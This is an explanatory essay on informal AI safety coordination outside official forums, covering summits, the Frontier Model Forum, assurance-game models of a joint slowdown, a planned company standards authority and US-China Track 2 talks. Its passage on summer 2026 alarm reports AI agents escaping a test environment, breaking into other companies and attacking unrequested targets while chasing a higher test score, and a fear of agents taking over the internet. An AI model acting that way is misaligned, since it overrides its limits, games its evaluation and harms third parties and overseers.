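# Informal coordination networks outside official AI safety forums

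## Official forums, informal networks and three tests for judging them

Informal coordination networks in AI safety are groups of companies, officials or experts who work together repeatedly on the risks of artificial intelligence without a treaty, a statute or a public mandate. Many publish neither a membership list nor a record of their talks. These networks operate alongside official forums, which are bodies and recurring meetings that governments have given a public mandate. An informal network that does work an official forum was set up to do is a parallel structure. Critics call it a shadow structure when it is hidden.

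Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) describes looser arrangements of this sort, including a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, a planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and a September 2026 White House accord in which six technology companies accepted voluntary safety measures with no formal enforcement. Observers disagree about whether such arrangements make AI safer. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can check what a network agreed and did, whether the network treats everyone alike, and whether anyone is accountable for it.

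### The official forums in December 2026

The most visible official forum is a series of international summits. The British government held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The agenda has moved away from safety. According to UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of cabinet papers from the Swiss ministries responsible for communications and foreign affairs, Bletchley focused on security risks, whereas Paris dealt mainly with using AI in the public interest and presenting France as a technology centre. The officials added that industrialised states had dominated the first three summits and that few delegates from the global South, apart from India's, had come to Paris.

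The fifth summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, the Swiss president said in the Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028*.

National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models for risks and develop the science of testing, formed their own forum in 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

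Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The members met again in Seoul in the summer of 2026, around the time they finished their first joint guidance, which is not binding. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI, describes the guidance as advice to independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out what a model can really do.

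The United Nations later set up a forum with a wider membership, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which all governments may take part. The General Assembly established it by resolution 79/325, and the first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations (2026) received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, planned to livestream the sessions and has scheduled the next one for New York in May 2027. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accompanies the Dialogue and will report every year. Its 40 members were selected from more than 2,600 candidates, and its chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The United Nations says members serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments and companies.

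### The Frontier Model Forum

Frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models, also have a standing body that fits neither category well. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the dated list in the Forum's *Publications*. The Forum's *Our mission* describes it as a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations. Member companies fund it through fees and fill its board. It says it does not lobby, although it has sent comments to US agencies and testified before a House subcommittee in June 2026.

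The Frontier Model Forum publishes its conditions of entry. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record on safety, and intends to contribute. For membership purposes, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. The report also names the six board members and lists revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year. By the end of July 2026, the Forum had also published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports on subjects such as biosafety thresholds and outside assessments of models.

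The part of its work that looks most like an informal network began in March 2025, when the members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out the scope:

- vulnerabilities, such as ways around a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model;
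- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. So far the six members share information only with one another, though the Forum wants to bring in other frontier companies and is exploring exchanges with governments. It reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but does not say what they were.

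The Forum therefore has more structure and a greater public presence than many intergovernmental groups. But its only mandate comes from its members, and the exchange central to its safety work happens in private.

### What makes an organisation informal

Mixtures like this are common among states, and political scientists have a definition for one version. Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, identify an informal intergovernmental organisation by three marks:

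1. Three or more states belong to it, and the people who attend for them are senior enough to make political commitments: heads of government, ministers, ambassadors, central bank governors.
2. The members state their shared expectations openly among themselves, perhaps in a communiqué or a memorandum of understanding, but sign no treaty.
3. They meet repeatedly, but have no permanent secretariat or headquarters.

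The Missile Technology Control Regime is a clear case. Its 35 member states follow a common policy on exports of missile technology, including a detailed list of items, though none is legally obliged to. Other cases are the G20 and the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Vabulas and Snidal count 149 such organisations since the Concert of Europe of 1815. They also list 235 "close calls", because each defining feature is a matter of degree. A group without a secretariat still needs someone to organise its meetings. In the G20 a rotating chair does this, and in the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls against chemical and biological weapons, two governments host the yearly meetings.

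The AI summits come close to meeting all three marks, since ministers or heads of government attend, the closing declarations are not binding, and each host acts as the secretariat. An official forum can thus be informal in its legal form, and it is official because governments convene it openly and in their own names. The institutes' network falls outside the definition because Vabulas and Snidal exclude groups of lower-level officials who handle technical matters and cannot commit their governments politically. The Frontier Model Forum falls outside it because its members are companies.

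*Informal Governance in World Politics*, by Westerwinter, Abbott and Biersteker, helps to locate informality more exactly by distinguishing between informality *of* institutions, *within* them and *around* them.

Informality of an institution means that it rests on something less than a treaty. One example is the Kimberley Process, in which governments, the diamond industry and campaign groups work to stop trade in diamonds that finance wars. The institutes' network is another. Its members could change its name, focus and coordinator around a single meeting because they had no treaty to amend. Such bodies often become more structured as they age. Westerwinter and colleagues point to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of financial regulators that may now operate as formally as some treaty organisations, but they do not think this development is inevitable.

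Informality within an institution consists of unwritten practices, which can shape even a body with a detailed charter. The US influences World Bank lending partly through such practices. In the same volume, Kersting and Kilby argue that presidents rely on them more when Congress has different preferences, because informal pressure at the Bank is politically easier at home than changing the US aid programme. The hosts of the AI summits are also chosen informally. UVEK and EDA told the Swiss cabinet in June 2025 that there was no formal procedure and that the previous, current and next hosts had come to act as "a kind of troika". Switzerland had expressed its interest at Bletchley and again in Paris, and a later paper in the same file listed India's official confirmation as still outstanding. Outsiders can follow this only because the papers were released under freedom-of-information law.

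Networks around an institution are looser still. Shared expertise holds them together, people come and go, and they meet when needed. Ambassadors to international organisations form such networks alongside the official procedures, and Westerwinter and colleagues cite research by Vincent Pouliot on how those contacts affect the conduct and outcome of negotiations. At the Paris summit, the Frontier Model Forum hosted a side event on company safety frameworks, where the panel also discussed steps towards common global standards. Networks of this type matter most while an issue is new and its official bodies are still taking shape, which describes AI fairly well. However, Westerwinter and colleagues restrict their volume to arrangements that include at least some states, so agreements among companies alone fall outside what their typology was meant to cover.

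Formality, then, is better treated as several features that vary separately than as a single line between official and unofficial.

| | UN Dialogue and Panel | AI summits | Institutes' network | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | General Assembly resolution | None beyond the host's invitation | Joint statements, no treaty | US non-profit |
| **Mandate** | From the General Assembly | From participating governments | From member governments | From member companies |
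| **Published membership** | Yes; 40 named panellists, Dialogue open to all states | No fixed membership | Yes; ten members | Yes; six companies |
| **Secretariat** | Joint secretariat of four UN offices | Each host supplies its own | Britain coordinates | Executive director |
| **Records** | Livestreams and panel reports | Closing declarations; host selection stays private | Guidance and blog posts | Briefs and annual report; shared safety information stays private |
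| **Enforcement** | None | None | None | None in public view |

No official AI forum has powers comparable to those of a strong treaty body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can send inspectors into a nuclear plant and refer a state to the Security Council. An informal network that cannot compel its members is therefore no weaker in this respect than the official forums.

### Verifiability, impartiality and accountability

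Verifiability is the ability to check what a network agreed and whether its members did it. Member verification is the ability of members to check one another's conduct, and outside verification is the ability of non-members to check it, including journalists, legislators, researchers and rival firms. A network can have one without the other. Vabulas and Snidal observe that states in informal organisations typically need not record formal votes or leave paper trails. This helps members speak frankly, but it leaves outsiders knowing less. Even the number of such organisations is uncertain, and Vabulas and Snidal warn that their data may favour groups that leave more of a trail.

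Outside verification does not require publishing everything. A full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. According to AISI, the Canadian member of the institutes' network has argued for being open about a test's purpose and methods, with "selective disclosure" of its hazardous details. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed making some results of biological safety tests public, sharing others with trusted experts and keeping the rest inside the company. A network can pass the verification test by giving an independent inspector access to secret material and the freedom to report what matters, but it fails if outsiders have only the members' word.

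Impartiality has its most exact meaning in humanitarian work. The Red Cross and Red Crescent movement defines it as aid given without discrimination by nationality, race, religion, class or political opinion, guided only by need and with the most urgent cases first. AI coordination does not involve ranking people by need, so an impartial network in this field is one that applies the same standards to its members, their rivals and outsiders. The size of the membership does not determine whether a network is impartial, since six companies could write a safety standard that treats a seventh fairly, and a body open to every state could write one that favours the strongest.

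Official status is no guarantee either. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the American member of the institutes' network, where it "will continue to advocate for U.S. interests", according to NIST (2026), the standards agency to which it belongs. In October 2026, an opinion writer in the Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* expected a coalition of frontier companies to set standards, endorsed by the leading government institutes, that India, outside the network, would have no means of testing for itself. The writer feared that India would become a "rule-taker", whether the standards came from official bodies or companies.

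The standard definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. It describes a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct to someone who can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. All of these elements have to be present, so publishing a report does not count if nobody can question its writers, nor does a hearing that cannot lead to consequences.

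The Swiss summit papers contain a small example of officials who owed an explanation to a body that could judge it, and who faced a consequence if they failed. The two ministries wanted to host on a budget of about 5 million francs and were about 2 million short. The cabinet told them to report back on whether they had found the money, and their own proposal had accepted that Switzerland could not host without it.

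Company networks usually have some accountability too, but to their own members. The Frontier Model Forum's director, for example, works under a board that the members fill. The Forum distinguishes information sharing, a continuing and largely voluntary exchange that depends on trust, from incident reporting, a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, usually required by a law or order. A company that briefs a regulator voluntarily has explained itself, but a reporting duty would remove its choice to stay silent. The Forum advises against letting information sharing trigger a duty to report, arguing that companies would then share less. If that is right, some of the candour that makes a private network useful depends on keeping its exchanges separate from the channels through which a public authority could hold the members to account.

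## How AI companies came to coordinate in private

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were racing to build the most capable AI models. By late September, people close to the three companies were describing a joint plan for a standards body, including a shortlist for its chair. The companies already exchanged safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, but that exchange lets each member set its own pace. Common standards, and possibly common limits on speed, are harder for rivals to agree on because a company that holds back can fall behind one that does not.

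### What talking can and cannot change

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. The table gives invented scores for how well each company does, with A's score first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A is sure that B will slow, A does best to slow as well, since it gets 4 instead of 3. A lead is worth less than a technology that both companies have had time to make safe. If A is sure that B will race, A races too, because slowing would leave it with nothing. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, one where both companies slow and one where both race, and both companies prefer the first.

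A's choice depends on the probability, p, that it thinks B will slow. Slowing scores 4p on average, and racing scores 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so slowing is better only when p is above two thirds. A company that thinks its rival is equally likely to slow or race will therefore race (2.5 against 2), although it would be better off if both slowed. If private talks raise its estimate to 0.8, slowing becomes better (3.2 against 2.8), even though the score for each outcome hasn't changed.

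Promises may not change that belief much. A company that secretly meant to race would make the same promise as an honest one, because it would get 3 instead of 2 if its rival slowed. Talks are more persuasive when the parties show each other things that are hard to fake, such as incident records or the findings of outside inspectors. Privacy can help, since few companies would want customers and investors to see the same records.

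Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, perhaps because a few months' lead would win most of the market, and slowing together is worth 4. A then does better by racing whether B races or slows. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and A races even when it is certain that B will keep its word. To deter cheating, a penalty such as a fine or a lost contract has to take away more than 1, or more than 2 if inspectors would catch a cheat only half the time.

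Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can punish a breach without a regulator. If A breaches and B races from then on, A gains 1 at first and loses 2 in every later period, so a patient company would comply. But B has to notice the breach and be able to catch up afterwards. A company that expected AI to speed up its own research might doubt that its rivals would ever catch up.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) placed the companies in the second game. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that experts think the labs want a neutral, government-backed arrangement that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules, which also fits the second game. Some employees described something closer to the first game. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, wrote that once people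 in the labs, in China and in the United States see that the others also want to slow down, "that's when coordination becomes possible". A company's public support for a joint slowdown does not show which description is right, because in both games each company prefers slowing together to racing together.

### Alarm, and a statement from inside the companies

Alarm built over several months. In April, according to Axios, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had taught itself to exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June the company called for a globally coordinated way to pause development and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies,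 Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Nolan, Hugging Face had found and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had paused training because of the episode.

A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers wrote that AI companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together did not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

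The statement came from employees, but their employers were involved. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the statement as companies, in replies that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

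*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list, made on the day of publication, with 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 were from Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI's, 191 from Google's and 62 from Meta's. A few days later, the programmer Simon Willison gave the total as 1,324. An estimate quoted by thezvi, based on LinkedIn headcounts, is that about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. A larger proportion of senior people signed, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

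The signers' comments beside their names show that they agreed on little else. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous, while Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan researched in advance to one improvised in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI was unsure whether automated research was the right target. His colleague Alex Zhao expected coordination among American companies to be fairly easy and saw competition with China as the much larger threat.

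They also disagreed about who should coordinate. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that democratic processes should decide the pace of progress, and that the first step was for companies to tell the public more about how they train frontier models and use them internally. Luke Drago, also of Thinking Machines, feared that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI into a few hands. By September, the three companies with the most signers were doing something close to what Schulman had proposed.

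### The official route stalls

They had apparently meant to start elsewhere. In July Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, had urged the United States to set up a body to test the strongest AI models before their public release. His model was FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), which carried a report by the news agency AFP. He expected industry to provide most of the money, partly because large-scale testing needs so much computing power. Hassabis was running Google's AI work at the time. He gave up that role in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

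Unnamed sources told the technology news site The Information that the White House considered a public-private body of this kind and drafted an executive order to create it. Summaries of their account give slightly different reasons why the plan stalled. Li Jia (李佳), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations may be true, since opponents outside a government often have allies inside it.

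White House officials then reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach a consensus within the industry before the government went any further. Legislation was also moving slowly in Congress before the November elections. If the sources are right, the companies were not meeting privately just to avoid the government. It is less clear whether they had begun talking before then. If they had, the failed order may have made those talks more important.

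### Private talks and a public essay

Amodei published his appeal for a slowdown on Saturday 12 September. The next day, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing a joint standards body before the essay appeared. The sources were again unnamed, but on 15 September OpenAI confirmed the main point, saying it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that had come from Hassabis's proposal. The chief executives' rapid agreement that weekend was therefore less spontaneous than it looked.

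In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. By "pacing" he meant giving companies time to make models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, while training continued.

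*Coordinated Pausing*, written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were recent models, had already set out a scheme for developers to pause jointly in response to tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought labs should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Amodei thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

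His plan had three parts. The first was to place outside evaluators permanently inside each company, which Anthropic committed to do alone. The second, which bears most directly on private coordination, was for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Some of the second part would need government help, he wrote, because of legal obstacles, which include antitrust law. But he argued that because laws take time, companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards", as quoted in The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

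Three of his competitors replied the same day, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records the order. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier appeals, wrote within about an hour that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. Eastern time. Hassabis agreed at 7 p.m. and added that the details still needed work. Altman also promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI. In an interview released that day, he said the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

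In the terms of the game, Altman's last two replies carry more weight than the endorsements, because evaluators can see things a company might prefer to hide and delaying a share sale has a cost. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the delay, though. Musk's support turned out to be narrower. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later said that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Rivals would find that kind of race harder to see. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI had raised the same problem when he signed the July statement, warning that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems.

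Musk also suggested that competing labs test one another's models before release, which would be a direct form of member verification. Zuckerberg argued instead that labs already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's review of the month. If he is right, neither version of the game applies, because each company would slow down when it needed to, whatever its rivals did. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence against him, since OpenAI paused only after its agents had broken into other firms.

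Other critics questioned the labs' motives or the group's membership. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise people would know the appeal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election ploy. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He objected to a few powerful labs in one country setting both the standards and the limits on speed, according to the Associated Press report *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* in the Los Angeles Times. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

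### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch their body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists the tasks that the sources described:

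- supporting outside organisations that test models before release;
- writing guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents;
- defining how the labs' existing voluntary commitments should work in practice;
- setting qualifications for independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the new authority should also test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does some testing. Some members thought the center lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and wanted the authority to run additional evaluations.

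The search for leaders crossed party lines. The reported candidates for chief executive were Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who had directed the White House science office under President Biden. Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg were on the list for chair. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Some of these people had not been formally approached, Li notes, so the list is better evidence of the kind of leaders the companies wanted than of who would take the jobs.

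Stan pointed out in late September that nobody had set out what the authority could do to a company that ignored it. This omission matters more than the list of tasks. A body that writes standards and certifies auditors gives each company better reasons to believe that the others are holding back, which may be enough in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would also need a way to penalize cheating.

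The companies have publicly confirmed only part of these accounts. OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working together and that the idea came from Hassabis. The Information's unnamed sources supplied the authority's name, tasks, candidates and timetable, and the account of the failed executive order. The articles by Li, Stan and Asianet Newsable retell that reporting, so they do not independently confirm it. Asianet Newsable says the three companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the plan.

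### Why the companies wanted a new body

All three already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. According to Li, who gives the only direct explanation for going outside it, the planners wanted a mechanism that had more power to enforce standards and could take part in testing. It is unclear whether this explanation came from the sources or is Li's own interpretation. The enforcement aim is also hard to reconcile with the lack of any settled enforcement powers.

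The Forum's membership may also have been a reason to create a new organisation. Meta is a member, members fill the Forum's board, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had publicly opposed the draft executive order. A new organisation would let the three companies proceed without first persuading him. This motive is inferred from the Forum's rules and Zuckerberg's position, and the companies do not appear to have given it themselves. A person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical of the effort and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating another institution.

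The plan left Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, outside the first round of assessments. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Microsoft and Amazon, the other two members of the Forum, are not among the reported founders either. The authority would write the tests that decide which models qualify, and it had not settled its membership rules. Some people in the industry worried that it would become a barrier to competitors, particularly open-model developers who had no part in writing the standards. A company outside the scheme would avoid its costs for now but might have no say in the rules it later had to meet.

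As of 5 December 2026, the companies do not seem to have announced a launch, a chief executive or a list of members, although the reported deadline had not yet passed. The White House's voluntary accord with six companies in September had also partly reopened the official route. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) put more weight on legislation and proposed five principles for it, including testing and auditing requirements and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. It also described the second step of Amodei's plan as governments and industry governing the pace together, whereas in September that step had been for companies to coordinate, with government support where the law required it.

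### Conditions that made private coordination possible

The companies had known one another and talked about safety for years before they planned a common authority. In 2026, they first came to see the race as more dangerous. In the assurance game, lowering the score for racing together from 2 to 1 reduces the confidence that A needs in B from two thirds to one half. Alarm can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, which talks cannot do. If a company comes to believe that even a lone winner would lose control of its models, the reward for racing alone falls. The incidents of the summer gave several companies the same evidence at about the same time.

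Washington's inaction left this alarm without an official outlet, which may explain why the companies coordinated in private. They may also have done so because they feared what Washington would do later. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pressing for a mandatory pause that would make the most advanced AI illegal. Events so far fit both explanations. The companies' response to a strict bill in Congress would help distinguish between them, since companies that had acted only because the government had not would be expected to welcome it.

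Having few companies at the frontier also made coordination easier. Suppose that slowing down is worthwhile only if every rival does the same, and that the companies decide independently. With one rival, A needs to be about 67% confident that the rival will slow down. In a group of three it needs to be about 82% confident in each of the other two, and in a group of ten about 96% confident in each of the other nine. In September, Alberto argued in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominated the frontier and that the others would struggle to catch up. The same calculation gives a reason to leave out a reluctant company such as Meta, as long as it is too far behind to take advantage. China is harder to leave out, and Amodei accepted that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over it allowed.

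The three companies also had relationships to build on. They had the Forum's information-sharing agreement, and the signatures on the July statement had shown employees at each firm who at other companies shared their concern. Some staff had worked for more than one of the three. Jacob Coxon, for example, whose resignation from Anthropic in September drew wide attention to the risks, had previously worked at OpenAI. These connections were weaker beyond the three companies. The only conspicuous absence thezvi found among the July signers was SpaceXAI, which was also not one of the authority's reported founders, even though Musk had been the first rival to endorse Amodei's essay.

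## How governments and private hosts built unofficial channels

The companies behind the planned standards authority all have American owners and deal mainly with one government. Coordination across borders is harder, above all with China, because the two governments distrust each other and a company that approaches foreign rivals on its own may alarm both. Several cross-border talks on AI safety have therefore relied on an outside host, such as a mediation group, a think tank or a king, who hosted talks in September 2026.

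### Geneva, 2023

In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese AI experts in Geneva. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, hosted the meetings. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state institutions, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. The article summarised the Financial Times report that made the meetings public in early 2024.

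The Financial Times also reported that Google DeepMind was briefed on the talks but sent nobody, and that the Chinese technology companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. This left the two sides unevenly matched. The North American participants worked for companies that trained advanced models and could take ideas straight to those companies' leaders. The Chinese participants could advise their government but could not promise anything on behalf of the three absent companies.

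One person involved thought that international standards on AI safety were impossible without agreement among this group, and that others would be easier to persuade afterwards. This is a good argument for a small meeting only if the developers that matter most attend.

A participant said the organisers had briefed White House, British and Chinese officials before the talks. When the Financial Times asked the Chinese embassy in London for comment, the embassy expressed general support for developing norms and standards by broad consensus, but neither confirmed an official role nor disowned the Chinese experts. Participants did not report reaching any agreement, but said they had discussed the risks of AI and encouraged investment in safety research, with the eventual aim of finding a scientific path to safer advanced systems.

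The Ditchley Foundation, working with the University of California, Berkeley, also brought Chinese participants together with leading AI researchers before the Bletchley summit that November, according to its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The foundation is a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs.

### How ideas pass through a Track 2 dialogue

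Diplomats call formal talks between governments Track 1. In a Track 2 dialogue, experts from different countries who hold no government office meet privately, often with their governments' knowledge. The Geneva meetings worked in much the same way, but they included company employees, who have commercial interests that academics and retired officials usually don't.

The talks on military AI that American and Chinese experts began in about 2018 show how ideas can pass between unofficial meetings and government. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes their meeting in May 2024. Before leaving for Thailand, the American team discussed its plans with Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices. The team hoped to finish proposed standards for testing military AI at the meeting, and planned to go over the results with the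 officials afterward.

Much of the contact with government is personal. One participant, a former senior US official, described debriefing old colleagues "over a beer" and hoped the Chinese participants did the same. The official also assumed somebody at every meeting was collecting intelligence on the Americans, and did not mind because a report would get their ideas to Beijing faster.

Officials who receive an idea this way can adopt it, change it or ignore it. R. David Edelman, a former US official, takes part in a separate dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast transcript, he said that participants explore ideas for policy rather than policies themselves, and that governments keep "total deniability" about the outcome. No government made the proposal, so a minister who dislikes it has nothing to withdraw. Edelman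 added that officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of dialogue or a fifty-page study of each problem, and depend on outsiders to do that work.

Some of the work is finding out that the two sides mean different things by the same term. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said the Americans and Chinese talked past each other about lethal autonomous weapons until both sides put their definitions in writing.

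In another exercise, one fictional country's weapon hit a plane and killed a pilot from another. The weapon's owner blamed a faulty algorithm. The group concluded that if relations were tense, nobody would believe this unless the owner could show how it had tested the weapon. According to the former official, the exercise helped persuade the Chinese side that general principles were not enough. The group then discussed testing and how a country could investigate an accident so that others would trust its findings and know the weapon would stay out of service until it was repaired.

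It is hard to say how much these talks influenced either government. One participant doubted that AI would have been among the seven results of the November 2023 summit between Presidents Biden and Xi without Track 2 talks, because someone had to make officials comfortable enough with the subject to recommend it to their leaders. The timing fits, since the experts had been discussing AI for about five years by then. But the participant is anonymous and was judging the group's own work. The claim is also difficult to check, because the talks are deniable and officials have little reason to credit a private meeting for an idea they took from it.

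### The official talks of 2024

The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in the same month as the Thailand meeting. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. The meeting produced no meaningful progress. Ryan Hass, another former US official in the Brookings dialogue, called it "shambolic" and blamed poor preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations of the agenda.

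Years of Track 2 talks had not prevented this mismatch. They may have helped put AI on the leaders' agenda, but diplomats still had to agree on the meeting's purpose and who should attend.

The Chinese delegation's interest in export controls also points to a limit of unofficial dialogue. Retired generals and professors can draft a testing standard together, partly because none of them can offer a concession in return. Only officials can change the rules on selling chips, so a government that wants them changed has good reason to raise the issue when officials meet. An agreement that is easy to reach in Track 2 may therefore become part of a larger bargain once governments take it up.

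### Official and unofficial dialogue in 2026

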